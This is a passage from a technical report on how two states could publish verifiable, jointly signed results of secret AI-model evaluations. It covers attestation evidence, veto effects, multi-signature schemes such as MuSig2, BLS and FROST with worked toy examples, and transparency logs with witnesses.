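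Two existing formats could carry most of the statement. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) defines a signed set of claims about a device or its software. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, made it a Proposed Standard in April 2025. The token has fields for random values, measurements and whether debugging is switched on, and one token can contain another. By default, software must ignore claims it doesn't understand, which would be dangerous here because C's program might skip the policy hash without a warning. So A and B would have to write a profile (a document that adapts the format to one purpose) that makes every field compulsory.

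Even standard fields can cause confusion. *ManaTEE* (Sun and Choi) describes TikTok's open-source system for testing secret models, which puts a hash of the model in the "eat_nonce" field. The IETF standard reserves this field for a fresh random value. A model's hash is the same in every run, so a checker that relied on this field could accept an old attestation as new. Sun and Choi say the signed results include a separate random value, which may prevent this in TikTok's system.

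The in-toto attestation format, designed to record how software was made, is maintained by its own open-source project and is not an IETF standard. An in-toto statement lists items by their hashes and adds a section whose contents the users define. Its usual envelope can hold several signatures over the same bytes, which suits a statement that both parties must sign. A and B would have to define their commitments as a new type of hash, because ordinary tools check a hash by recomputing it from the file. In-toto is probably better for the statement as a whole, and the Entity Attestation Token for evidence about the hardware.

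### Evidence that C can still check in ten years

To check an attestation, C needs the manufacturer's certificates, which link the chip's key to a main key that C already trusts. Today C can download them. In ten years the manufacturer may have closed the website or withdrawn the chip, and some of the certificates may have expired. A and B should therefore store these items with each statement:

- the attestation exactly as the hardware produced it
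- every certificate between the chip's key and the manufacturer's main key
- the manufacturer's list of withdrawn certificates on the day of the run
- the timestamp and the timestamping authority's certificates
- the source code and build instructions that give the expected measurement

C should get the main key directly from the manufacturer and keep its own copy, because A and B could supply a false key with matching certificates.

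A short report that the attestation passed would not be enough. Lundblade and colleagues distinguish between evidence, which the device produces, and attestation results, which a verifier produces after checking the evidence. The verifier may use its own rules to reduce many measurements to a single pass or fail. If A and B kept only that result, C would have to trust the verifier and could not repeat the check.

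The timestamp matters more as the attestation gets older. Suppose researchers find a flaw in 2031 that lets anyone forge attestations from this type of chip. A forger could then produce a perfect attestation for round 5, but not a timestamp from 2028. C could still accept the original, unless it believed that A or B had known about the flaw three years before everyone else. The authority's signature will age too, so A and B should have the whole file timestamped again before the authority's certificate expires.

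Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each outsider can choose which attestation to trust. This would also give A and B a fallback if one type of chip had a flaw. But every additional enclave holds the model and the questions, so a single broken one could leak both.

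## Requiring both parties' signatures

State A's signature on the statement for round 5 could mean that A allowed the run, that it approves the result's release, or that it publicly endorses the result. If the policy reads only "both parties sign", A may think it can block the release of a bad score, while State B thinks A is merely acknowledging the score. The policy should specify each of these acts and when it takes place.

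### Approving a run, releasing a result and vouching for it

| Act | When | What it protects against | How a party could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the run | Before the enclave decrypts anything | An unknown program, swapped inputs or an extra run | Staying away when it expects a bad result |
| Approving the release | After the party has seen the result | An output with something in it that the policy forbids | Blocking results it dislikes |
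| Vouching for the result | At or after publication | A later denial | Refusing, to cast doubt on a bad result |

The release program already checks that both sides have approved the run. Requiring them to approve the release as well adds almost nothing here, because an official would find no hidden secret in three digits from a closed list. Approving the release makes more sense if the enclave produces written text. Even then, A and B should leave that approval to someone who gains nothing from the result, such as an official of a neutral state, and let that person remove only listed kinds of secrets.

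A can sign "A accepts this statement as the outcome of round 5 under the policy named in it". It can't honestly sign "this model is safe", because it can't know whether B's questions were good. Both parties' signatures show State C that they accept the result, but don't rule out that they agreed on a false one.

A signature given for one purpose must not be accepted for another. The first line of each document should give the document's purpose, as "result-statement-1" does in the example, and each state should use separate keys for approvals and for vouching.

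### What a veto does to the published record

Suppose A may block a result after seeing it, and nobody records the block. A's model has a true rate of 22 per cent, which belongs in band 3, but an evaluation puts it in band 2 by chance about 15 per cent of the time. If B wrote new questions each quarter and A blocked every result above band 2, the chance of at least one result being published within two years would be about 73 per cent. Every published result would place the model in band 2. Each would be genuine, with a valid attestation and two valid signatures, but C would still get the wrong idea of the model.

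B has its own reasons to block results. If A's scores are reassuringly low, B loses an argument for putting pressure on A. Suppose A blocks bands 3 and 4 and B blocks band 1. Then only band 2 can be published, whatever the model can do, so C learns nothing from the published band.

A veto can also give away the result it hides. A and B might publish 00 for a blocked result so that it looks like a failed run. If C thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of band 4, knows that A blocks that band, and expects 5 per cent of other runs to fail, then on seeing 00 it should put the chance of band 4 at:

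0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 69 per cent

A would have kept the band out of the record and still persuaded C that its model is probably dangerous.

### Three ways to deal with the veto

Only nine statements are possible in each round, so each state could accept the result in advance by signing all nine before the run and sending the encrypted signatures to the enclave. The enclave would release only the two signatures, one from each state, on the statement that matches the result. If the others leaked, someone could attach real signatures to a false result, so C would also have to check that the attestation contains the same digits as the signed statement.

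A simpler method is for A and B to add a sentence to the approvals, which already include the key that the enclave created when it started: "We accept as the outcome of round 5 whatever statement the enclave with this key attests". The final attestation has to contain the same key, so that C can match it to the approvals. A and B would also have to publish the approvals, with commitments to the inputs instead of plain hashes.

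A knows roughly how its model will do from its own tests, so it can still avoid a bad result by refusing to approve the run that quarter. Each state should therefore publish its approval by a fixed date, so that everyone can see whose is missing. A quarter without A's approval should count as a 00 towards the rule that applies the duties of band 4 after two doubtful quarters, but a quarter without B's should not.

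**Releasing the result after a deadline.** The parties have a fixed period to object, such as seven days, and then the result comes out even if they do. It is safer for the enclave to send the attested statement to A and B at the same moment than to hold it until the deadline, because the party that rents the enclave can switch it off and the operator may be able to change its clock. Once the deadline has passed, either party can publish the statement without the other's help.

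A party may block a result, but the public log then shows that it did, in an entry marked "withheld." This discourages vetoes without preventing them, and C will guess the reason. "Withheld" also becomes a tenth possible result, which raises the most a round can reveal from 3.17 to 3.32 bits.

A and B should accept the results in advance and let either side publish them on the fixed date. Each then has seven days to sign the complete statement, including the hash of the evidence, which nobody knew before the run. A missing signature no longer delays publication. C can take it to mean that one side disputes the result, and that side can request the second check that the policy provides. The drawback is that both governments commit themselves to a number they haven't seen, and a fault in the scoring code could embarrass either of them until the second check is complete.

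### A missing signature does not keep a result secret

A rule that no result is valid without both signatures affects only what people believe. If the enclave prints 531 and A refuses to sign, B still knows the model is in band 3 and can tell a newspaper. To keep an unapproved result from leaving the enclave, A and B need one of two mechanisms.

The release program can check the approvals itself, as in the pseudocode. Without both approvals it decrypts nothing, so there is no result to leak.

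Alternatively, the enclave can encrypt the result so that A and B can decrypt it only together. Suppose the result is 531. The enclave picks a random number from 0 to 999, such as 712, adds it to 531 and drops the thousands, which gives 243. It publishes 243 and splits 712 into two random parts, giving 405 to A and 307 to B. A alone learns nothing about the result, because every result is still possible, depending on B's part. Together, they add their parts to get 712, subtract that from 243 and add 1,000 to get 531.

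A could lie about its part. If it announced 406, the result would come out as 530. The enclave therefore has to attest a commitment to the true result at the same time, and split the commitment's random number between A and B in the same way.

This mechanism brings back the veto, since either side can refuse to unlock the result. It suits material that either side should be able to keep closed, such as a sealed record for disputes, but not the quarterly result. A variant splits the key into three parts, any two of which unlock the result, and gives the third to a neutral state. Neither side can then block the result alone, but the neutral state and one party can together open it against the other's wishes.

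### Two ordinary signatures side by side

The simplest joint signature is a file with the statement and two signatures. A and B each sign the same agreed bytes with their own key, and C checks both signatures. If one is missing or invalid, C can see whose it is. The two states don't have to be online at the same time, and they can use different signature methods.

Cryptographers have developed more compact alternatives, which combine several signers' contributions into one signature. *MuSig2* (Nick, Ruffing and Seurin) gives cryptocurrency as one motive, because users store signatures permanently on a shared ledger and short ones save money. A and B have only eight results to sign, so they would gain little from shorter signatures. The compact methods still matter to them, partly because vendors will offer them and partly because a badly designed one lets one state sign for both.

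### A joint Schnorr signature in small numbers

Most of these methods build on the Schnorr signature. It uses a public number g and arithmetic in which only remainders count. A signer with the private key x publishes X = g^x. To sign a message m, the signer picks a fresh secret random number r, called a nonce, and computes:

R = g^r, c = H(X, R, m), s = r + c·x

H is a hash function, and c is called the challenge. The signature is the pair (R, s). Anyone can check it with the equation g^s = R·X^c, which holds because g^(r + c·x) = g^r·(g^x)^c. The numbers used in actual signatures have dozens of digits, and nobody knows a practical way to work out x from X on today's computers.

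Two parties can share the work because exponents add up when powers are multiplied. A has the keys x₁ and X₁ and the nonce r₁, and B has x₂, X₂ and r₂. They exchange R₁ = g^r₁ and R₂ = g^r₂ and set:

X = X₁·X₂, R = R₁·R₂, c = H(X, R, m)

Each then computes a share, s₁ = r₁ + c·x₁ or s₂ = r₂ + c·x₂, and they add the shares to get s. The result passes the ordinary check, since:

g^s = g^(r₁ + r₂)·g^(c·(x₁ + x₂)) = R·X^c

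For a small example, let g = 2 and keep only remainders after division by 23. The powers of 2 then repeat every 11 steps, so exponents count modulo 11. Suppose the hash function gives c = 5:

| | A | B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private key | 3 | 4 | 7, which neither needs to know |
| Public key | 2³ = 8 | 2⁴ = 16 | 8 × 16 = 128, remainder 13 |
| Private nonce | 5 | 9 | |
| Public nonce | 2⁵ = 32, remainder 9 | 2⁹ = 512, remainder 6 | 9 × 6 = 54, remainder 8 |
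| Share | 5 + 5 × 3 = 20, remainder 9 | 9 + 5 × 4 = 29, remainder 7 | 9 + 7 = 16, remainder 5 |

The joint signature is (8, 5). To check it, C computes 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. On the other side of the equation, 13⁵ leaves 4, and 8 × 4 = 32 also leaves 9.

### How one state could sign for both

This simple version has a serious flaw, which B can exploit by waiting until A has published its key, 8. B picks the private key 2, whose public key is 4, but announces 4 divided by 8 as its own public key. Dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 3 here, because 8 × 3 = 24 leaves 1, so B announces 12. The joint key is 8 × 12 = 96, which leaves 4. B knows the private key for 4, so it can sign any statement in the name of both states, including one that puts A's model in band 4.

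Cryptographers call this a rogue-key attack. One defence is for each state to prove that it knows the private key behind its public key, for example by signing a fresh message chosen by the other. B would fail this test because it never learned the private key for 12. Nick and colleagues consider such proofs cumbersome because they complicate key management and don't fit existing key formats. This matters for a currency with millions of keys, but two states that exchange one key each can complete the proofs in a single meeting.

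MuSig, the three-round predecessor of MuSig2, avoids the need for a proof by raising each key to a power that depends on both keys:

a₁ = H(X₁, X₂; X₁), a₂ = H(X₁, X₂; X₂), X = X₁^a₁·X₂^a₂

The shares become s_i = r_i + c·a_i·x_i. Suppose B announces 12 again and the hash function gives a₁ = 4 and a₂ = 3. Then 8⁴ leaves a remainder of 2, 12³ leaves a remainder of 3, and the joint key is 6. B's private key is useless because it matches 4, not 6. B would need a public key that cancels 8⁴, but each new key it tries changes both exponents unpredictably.

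### Why MuSig2 uses two nonces

A dishonest signer can also attack the nonces. In the simple version, B sees A's public nonce before choosing its own, so it can influence the challenge. That does little harm in one session, but if B can open many sessions at once, it can choose its nonces so that A's shares add up to a signature on a message A never saw. Nick and colleagues calculate that with 128 open sessions and keys of a common size, the attack takes about 2³⁹ steps, which an ordinary computer can manage. With somewhat more than 256 sessions, it takes almost no time.

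The original MuSig prevents this with an extra round in which each signer first sends a hash of its nonce, so that nobody can choose a nonce to suit the other's. MuSig2 saves that round. Each signer sends two nonces, and the software combines them:

R_i = R_i,1·R_i,2^b, where b is a hash of the joint key, all the nonces and the message

If B changes its nonces, b changes, and so does the nonce that A effectively uses, so B no longer has the fixed target that the attack requires. Nick and colleagues prove the method secure, although their proof relies on a stronger mathematical assumption than the proof for the original MuSig. A and B sign once a quarter and would hardly notice an extra round, so they could use the older version. They could also keep only one session open at a time.

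Using a nonce twice exposes the signer's private key in every version. Suppose A signs with the nonce 5 and the challenge 5, which gives the share 9, and then reuses the nonce with the challenge 4. The second share is 5 + 4 × 3 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11. Because the challenges differ by 1, B can subtract the second share from the first to get A's private key, 3.

This can happen by accident. *MuSig2*, a blog post by the Bitcoin technology company Blockstream, describes a user who saves an open session to a hard drive, backs up the drive, finishes the session, restores the backup and finishes the session again. The two signatures share a nonce, and together they expose the key. Backing up everything therefore puts a government at greater risk of exposing its key.

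An unfinished joint signature has little value as evidence. Nick, Ruffing and Jin (2022) warn in *MuSig2 for BIP340-compatible Multi-Signatures* that a single share is not a signature, because someone without the private key can forge a share. So if B never sends its share, A can't use its own to prove to the public that it was willing to sign, though it could if the two parties used separate ordinary signatures.

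The finished signature also looks like a single signer's, so C has to get X₁ and X₂ from the two states and compute the joint key itself. If someone hands C a key labelled "A and B", C can't tell whether two states or one person controls it.

### BLS signatures

BLS signatures, named after their inventors Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, need no nonces. They use a pairing, a function e that moves exponents outside: e(g^a, h^b) = e(g, h)^(a·b). The signer turns the message into a number h, using a method anyone can repeat, and computes the signature h^x. The verifier checks whether e(g, h^x) = e(X, h).

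If A and B sign the same statement, anyone can multiply their signatures into one. With the private keys 3 and 4, h³·h⁴ = h⁷, and C compares e(g, h⁷) with e(g⁷, h). The library documented in Bouncy Castle's *Class BLS12_381ProofOfPossession* reduces the check to one equation in this way, however many parties have signed. B can sign weeks after A, and they don't need to exchange any messages first. Until someone combines the signatures, C can check each one on its own, so it is easy to tell whose is missing.

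The rogue-key attack works here too. To prevent it, the Bouncy Castle software lets signers prove they hold their private keys, and Boneh, Drijvers and Neven (2018) describe a version that is secure without such proofs. The technical specification, *BLS Signatures* (Boneh, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), was still a draft in July 2026. BLS would suit a treaty whose 150 members all sign the same statement, but it gives A and B little advantage over two plain signatures.

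### FROST and a neutral third signer

A multi-signature requires every party to sign, while a threshold signature requires only a set number of key-share holders, such as two out of three. The best-known threshold design for Schnorr signatures is FROST. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify it in RFC 9591, which was published as an informational document rather than a standard.

FROST hides the private key in a polynomial. For two out of three, this is a straight line. Take the private key 7 from the small example and the line 7 + 3x, again modulo 11. A gets the value at x = 1, which is 10. B gets the value at x = 2, which leaves 2, and a neutral State D gets the value at x = 3, which leaves 5. One point doesn't determine a line, so a single share reveals nothing about the key beyond what the public key does. Two points determine it, and each pair can get back to 7 by multiplying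 its shares by fixed numbers:

| Signers | Calculation modulo 11 |
|---|---|
| A and B | 2 × 10 − 1 × 2 = 18, remainder 7 |
| A and D | 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, remainder 7 |
| B and D | 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4, remainder 7 |

The signers never assemble the full key. In the first round, each sends two public nonces, which the software combines much as MuSig2 does. In the second, each multiplies its key share by its fixed number and by the challenge, adds its combined nonce and sends the result. A coordinator adds up the results and publishes the signature. The coordinator learns no secrets, but it can block the signature.

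When any two of the three states can sign, A can no longer stop a signature by refusing, because B and D can sign without it. However, A and D can also sign without B. In the small example, if the two signers' nonces are 5 and 9 and the challenge is 5, all three pairs produce the same signature, (8, 5). Real nonces are random, so real signatures differ, but they still can't be used to tell which pair made them. If B's minister denies that B signed, C can't check the denial from the signature.

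Because the arrangement is meant to show that two particular states agree, its signatures must show who signed. Micali, Ohta and Reyzin (2001) designed multi-signatures that any subgroup can make and that let anyone verify which members signed. A, B and D can get the same effect with ordinary signatures and a published rule that a statement counts as agreed if A and B have signed it, and as "confirmed by D, disputed by A" if only B and D have.

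FROST can also require two out of two signers, but then it has no advantage over MuSig2 for A and B. Either state can still block the signature, and the key is harder to set up. FROST can identify a signer that sends a false share, but Connolly and colleagues leave it to the application to detect a signer that sends nothing.

### Creating, keeping and replacing keys

For two plain signatures, each state creates its keys on its own equipment. At a meeting, each signs a fresh message that the other has chosen, and both states then publish both public keys. C should get A's key from A and B's key from B, and check that both states list the same pair.

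Before the parties can sign with FROST, each needs a share of a private key. One method uses a trusted dealer, who creates the key, hands out the shares and then deletes the key and all the shares it holds. The recipients can check that their shares are consistent, but they cannot check that the dealer kept no copy, and a dealer with a copy could sign for everyone. Rival states would be unlikely to accept anyone in that role. They could instead use distributed key generation, in which no one ever holds the whole key, but RFC 9591 does not specify a procedure for it.

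FROST is more useful inside each government. A could split its key among its foreign ministry, AI agency and cabinet office, and require any two of them to sign. A single corrupt official then couldn't sign for A, and losing one share wouldn't stop A from signing. One version of FROST produces signatures that work with existing software for Ed25519, a common signature method. C would therefore see an ordinary signature by A, and doesn't need to know which officials took part. Each government can also appoint its own dealer.

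The officials should read what they sign. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message, so that nobody can get them to sign arbitrary ones. Officials cannot do this if the signing device displays only a hash. The device should show every line of the statement, and the officials should compare the policy, the commitments and the run number with the approvals.

Keys will get lost in an arrangement that lasts for years. Each state should register a backup key in advance, store it in a different place and allow it to sign only the appointment of a new main key. With plain signatures, A can replace its key without affecting B's. With MuSig2, replacing either key changes the joint key, so C has to compute it again. With two-out-of-two FROST between the states, if either loses its share, both have to create a new key together.

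Theft is harder to handle because a state could invent one. If A dislikes the result of round 5, it could claim that its key was stolen and its signature forged. A and B should agree that a report of theft applies only to signatures made after the report reaches the public record. Any signature with an earlier timestamp stays valid unless A objected to it within the seven days. A real thief could still misuse the key before A noticed, but would also need B's signature and a matching attestation to forge a complete statement.

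### Signatures that resist quantum computers

Schnorr and BLS signatures, and therefore MuSig2 and FROST, would fail against a sufficiently large quantum computer, which could compute private keys from public ones. Nobody has built such a machine yet, but C may want to check the statement for round 5 in ten or twenty years. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signature standards by 2035. An old signature could still be used in combination with a new one, provided the combination stays secure as long as either signature does.

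NIST has standardized quantum-resistant signatures for single signers, including ML-DSA, which relies on lattice problems, and SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions. Threshold versions are much less mature. In a Schnorr signature, the shares add up, but an ML-DSA signer has to discard any attempt in which certain numbers come out too large, because those numbers would reveal something about the key. Several signers would have to make this check together without showing each other their numbers.

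The call, published in January 2026, invites researchers to submit threshold methods for public analysis. By autumn 2026, NIST had collected 60 preview papers in three phases. Three teams, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, propose threshold versions of ML-DSA, and two of them say that patents or patent applications may cover their work. ATMACA proposes a threshold version of FALCON, a lattice-based method that NIST is standardizing, and Haystack and TALH work with hash-based signatures.

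The previews are only plans, with a main text of at most six pages. Under the original timetable, complete specifications and code were due by 19 October 2026 and a first NIST report was expected around 2027, but NIST later left the deadline for complete submissions open until after the third phase of talks. That report would describe the proposals without making them standards. Progress on older methods has also been slow, and NIST still lists its notes on threshold Schnorr signatures as a draft from 2022. A and B should therefore not plan on an approved threshold version of ML-DSA for an arrangement that starts in the next year or two.

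The parties don't need a dedicated scheme for quantum-resistant joint signatures, because two ML-DSA signatures side by side serve the same purpose. At the middle security level, each signature is about 3.3 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for Ed25519, so the 16 signatures from eight rounds would fit into 53 kilobytes.

### When two plain signatures are enough

Two plain signatures are the better choice when there are few signers, the outside checker can store all their public keys, and it matters who signed. All three conditions hold for A and B. Each should sign every statement twice, once with Ed25519 and once with ML-DSA, and C should accept a statement only if all four signatures are valid.

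Plain signatures also let rival states avoid relying on each other's cryptography. If B distrusts American standards, it can sign with its own national method while A uses NIST's. If one method has a secret weakness, an attacker could forge only that state's signature. MuSig2, BLS and FROST all require the signers to use the same mathematics, so a single weakness would let an attacker forge the whole signature.

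## Publishing signed results in append-only logs

Suppose State A and State B have both signed the statement for round 5, and a journalist receives a copy. The signatures show that both states accepted this result, but not that it is the only one, because A and B could have run the test three times and signed three statements. They could also have withdrawn this statement since signing it. Someone who holds seven valid statements can't tell whether there was an eighth. The run number and the hash of the previous statement help, but A and B could keep two chains of statements, each complete in itself, and show them to different people.

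A transparency log makes this much harder. It is a public record that an operator can add entries to, but nobody can remove or alter an entry unnoticed. The programming language Go has such a log for the hashes of published software modules. As Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains, an attacker who releases a malicious version of a module can't hide its entry. Users don't have to trust the log's operator, because independent parties keep checking it.

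### A tree of eight entries

These logs use a Merkle tree, the structure with which B can also commit to its 400 questions. After two runs, A and B's log might contain these entries:

1. The release policy
2. The expected measurement of the enclave's software
3. Run 1 (round 1): approvals by A and B
4. Run 1: the result
5. Run 1: signatures by A and B
6. Run 2 (round 2): approvals by A and B
7. Run 2: "no result"
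8. Run 2: signatures by A and B

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so suppose that each entry's hash is a number below 100. To combine two neighbouring hashes, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the products and keep the last two digits. Entries 1 and 2 have the hashes 12 and 47, and 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 = 365, which gives 65. Repeating this for every pair, and then for pairs of pairs, leaves a single number, the root:

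```
                    73
            /               \
          99                 68
        /    \             /    \
      65      72         61      55
     /  \    /  \       /  \    /  \
    12  47  85  31     66   9  53  28
entry 1  2   3   4      5   6   7   8
```

Suppose State C knows the root, 73, and wants to confirm that the log contains entry 7, the failed run. C hashes the entry and gets 53. The operator then supplies three numbers, 28, 61 and 99, which are called an inclusion proof. C combines 53 with 28 to get 55, combines 61 with 55 to get 68, and combines 99 with 68 to get 73. This matches the root, so entry 7 is in the log. If someone had altered the entry and its hash had become 54, the same steps would have given 20.

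The toy rule is easy to cheat because anyone can find other numbers that produce 73. Real logs use a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, also adds one byte to the front of an entry and a different byte to the front of a pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For 1,048,576 entries, the proof has 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

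C also needs to know that the log has only grown since C's last visit. Suppose C saved the root, 24, after entry 6. The operator now supplies 99, 61 and 55. C first combines 99 with 61 and gets the old root, 24. It then combines 61 with 55 to get 68, and 99 with 68 to get the new root, 73. Both calculations use the same 99 and 61, which stand for the first six entries, so none of those entries has changed. The three supplied hashes are called a consistency proof, which for a log of n entries needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes.

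*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) describes a routine in which each reader saves the size and root of the latest log it has seen and rejects any newer root that comes without a valid consistency proof.

With three entries per run, A and B's log will have about 30 entries after two years, so C can download them all and recompute the root. The short proofs become useful if many states share one log, or if A and B use a public log with millions of entries.

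### When readers see different histories

The operator can still keep two versions of the log, one where the result of round 3 stands and one where A and B have withdrawn it, and show C one version and the journalist the other. Every proof succeeds for both readers, because each version is consistent with itself. Laurie and colleagues admit that their system doesn't prevent this split view and that readers therefore have to trust each log's operator.

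Keeping up a split view is risky for the operator. Each reader accepts only extensions of the history it has already seen, so the operator can never merge the two versions. If C and the journalist ever compare their roots for the same number of entries, they will see that the operator signed two conflicting versions.

Witnesses make this comparison routine. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it signed. When the log grows, the witness asks for a consistency proof and countersigns the new root only if the proof is correct, so an honest witness never signs two conflicting histories. According to the specification *tlog cosignature*, readers can require a set number of countersignatures before they trust an inclusion proof.

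Monitors, not witnesses, read the entries and check whether they are true. *Can I get a witness network*, from transparency.dev, explains that a witness to a log of device software couldn't tell whether the software was legitimate. A witness for A and B therefore needs only a small computer and a well-protected key, and doesn't need knowledge of AI or access to secrets.

### How many witnesses must be honest

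Suppose there are n witnesses, f of them are dishonest, and readers require k countersignatures. The dishonest witnesses can sign both versions of a split log, but each honest one signs only one version. That makes at most 2f + (n − f) = n + f signatures, and the two versions together need 2k. A split view is therefore impossible if:

2k > n + f

Dishonest witnesses could also refuse to sign anything. The log can carry on without them only if k ≤ n − f. Both conditions can hold only if n > 3f, so more than two thirds of the witnesses must be honest:

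| Witnesses | Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses the log can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 |

It is safer for A and B to name one witness each and for the states that rely on the results to name the other five. A and B could instead choose two witnesses each and let those four choose three more, much as two sides choose arbitrators. That would protect A and B from each other, but it might not protect C if A and B were working together. If all four of their witnesses cheated, each version of a split log would need only one more signature, and the three honest witnesses could unknowingly supply both.

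Requiring six signatures out of seven would prevent a split view even with four dishonest witnesses. But A's own witness and one friendly state could then stop the log by refusing to sign, which would give A back the veto that the advance approvals removed. Five out of seven is probably the better choice. The release policy should also include the list of witnesses, because all readers have to use the same one.

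Suitable witnesses include the cybersecurity agencies of neutral states, national archives, universities and international organizations such as the CTBTO. An international organization would probably need its members' consent, while a university could start within weeks. The witnesses should come from several legal systems, so that no single government can order enough of them to sign or stay silent.

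Software must also count the witnesses correctly. Docker's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in a program that was supposed to require entries from several independent logs. The program counted entries instead of logs, so several forged entries from one compromised log could meet the requirement. C should likewise count each government as one witness, even if its foreign ministry and AI institute have separate keys.

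### What public logs have caught and missed

Certificate Transparency is the best-known use of these logs. Websites prove their identity with certificates from certification authorities, but a mistaken or corrupt authority can issue a certificate to someone who doesn't own the site. Public logs let a site's owner see every logged certificate for that site, though they don't prevent an authority from wrongly issuing one.

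In 2015, Google found a log entry for a google.com certificate that it had never requested, issued by Symantec, then one of the largest authorities. Investigations turned up many more improper certificates, and in 2018 Google's browser Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates. The logs work less well when nobody reads them. In September 2025, the internet company Cloudflare reported that a Croatian authority had issued 12 certificates for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 without permission, starting in February 2024. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare's monitoring had missed them. A and B's log therefore needs at least one monitor with a duty to read each entry, and C should appoint its own.

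A log also has to be hard to bypass. Apple uses one for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the log lists the measurements of all software on these servers, and a user's device sends data only to a server whose attested measurement is in the log. Software that Apple left out of the log would therefore receive no requests. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that researchers can use to check the log's consistency.

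Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaces it. Devices may therefore rely on a program for weeks before outsiders can examine it. This delay may be acceptable for a company that updates its software often, but A and B run the same release code for two years and should publish it before round 1.

Browsers are less strict than Apple's devices. A certificate log that accepts a certificate returns a signed promise to add it soon. Sachde points out that browsers don't check whether the log kept every such promise. Instead, they require promises from two logs, which protects users as long as the logs' operators don't collude. C should insist on the inclusion proof rather than accept a promise.

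### What it takes to run a log

Rekor, the public log of the open-source project Sigstore, records signatures on software. Sigstore ran it on a best-effort basis from early 2021 and sometimes had to reset its data, even though the log was meant to be permanent. Sigstore later declared the service ready for general use, with staff on call around the clock and a target of 99.5 per cent availability, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year.

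Rekor's second version became generally available in October 2025. It stores the tree as small fixed files, called tiles, which ordinary web servers can copy and deliver, so it costs less to run and needs less maintenance. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* says the project will periodically open a new log and freeze the old one. It advises users to store the inclusion proof they receive at upload, and says witnessing will come "soon". The following month's release notes list witnessing as enabled. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that one of the company's software projects already uses the new version by default.

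Certificate log operators face similar demands. Logs in Apple's programme must be available 99 per cent of the time, add each promised certificate within 24 hours, and never show conflicting views of their contents.

A and B could run a log of 30 entries on almost any computer, so most of the cost would be in security and staff. The small joint office that could manage their contracts could also run the log. It wouldn't need staff on call all year. But an outage on the day of a result would look like silence, so the policy should allow a 24-hour grace period. The office could also upload each new root to Rekor, which would cost almost nothing and leave a dated copy outside the control of A, B and the witnesses.

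In June 2026 the IETF published SCITT, a general architecture for logs of signed statements. It is a specification, so it provides no evidence about costs, but several of its rules suit A and B. The service must record in the log its rules for accepting statements, and it must show everyone with access the same sequence of entries. After adding a statement, it issues a receipt containing an inclusion proof and the service's signature. Anyone can check the receipt offline, so C could still use it in ten years even if the log had closed.

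A published admission rule would keep the joint office from quietly rejecting an inconvenient entry. For instance, the rule could require the office to accept any approval, result or objection validly signed by A or B. If A complained that the office had rejected its objection, anyone could check the objection against the rule.

### Logging a run before it starts

If A and B logged only results, they could leave out the runs they disliked. They should therefore log each run before anyone can know its result. Certification authorities can similarly log a "precertificate", which announces a certificate they are about to issue.

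Before round 1, A and B make two entries: the policy, which includes the commitment to B's questions, and the expected measurement. Each run then adds three entries. For round 5, which is run 6, they could look like this:

| Entry | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 30 March 2028, 12:00 | A's and B's approvals, with the run number, the commitments and the enclave's key |
| 19 | 31 March 2028, 12:00, plus 24 hours' grace | The attested statement with the result, or "no result" |
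| 20 | 7 April 2028, 12:00 | A's and B's signatures on the complete statement, or an objection |

The release program should decrypt the model and the questions only after receiving an inclusion proof for entry 18 and five witness signatures. This check adds a few lines to the program, and C can then tell from the program's measurement that every run of this software was logged before it began. The approvals name one enclave's key, so A and B can't use the same entry for several runs and pick the result they like best.

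The log now shows when an approval or a result is missing. If A hasn't approved by noon on 30 March, entry 18 contains only B's approval. If entry 18 is complete but no result follows by noon on 1 April, C counts the run as 00, the code for "no result". The deadline needs a clock that A and B don't control. Witnesses can provide one, since IETF's *Updates in witness ecosystem* (2024) lists timestamping among the services a witness may offer.

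A run can also fail without the enclave attesting anything, for example because of a power cut. A and B then have to write the "no result" entry themselves, and C can see that it has no attestation. Hidden evaluation code might be able to cause such a crash, so the parties should count "no result, no attestation" as a tenth outcome in the leakage budget. This raises the leakage counted for each run from 3.17 to 3.32 bits.

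The procedure can't stop A and B from rehearsing together in secret. They could remove the log check from the program and run it. C would reject any statement from the modified program because its measurement would be wrong, but A and B would already know the score and could replace the model before the official run.

### What the log gives away

The log shows how many runs took place, when, and which failed. The IETF warns that such data can reveal the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its products. For A and B, most of this information is harmless because the schedule is public. The statement for round 5 includes the run number, 6, so readers already know that one earlier attempt failed. The log also shows that the failure was in round 2, and the day it happened.

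Unscheduled entries are more revealing. If B requests a second check two days after a result, a rival can infer that B expected a different band. A and B have several ways to hide such entries:

| Method | What outsiders see at once | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Open entries | Every result, failure and dispute, with its time | Rivals can look for patterns |
| Commitments that A and B open later | The number of entries and their times | C can't react to a dangerous result in time |
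| Entries that A and B add after a delay | Nothing | Missing entries go unnoticed, and A and B can decide afterwards what to enter |
| A fixed number of commitments each quarter, some of them empty | Nothing unusual | The same delay for C as with other commitments |

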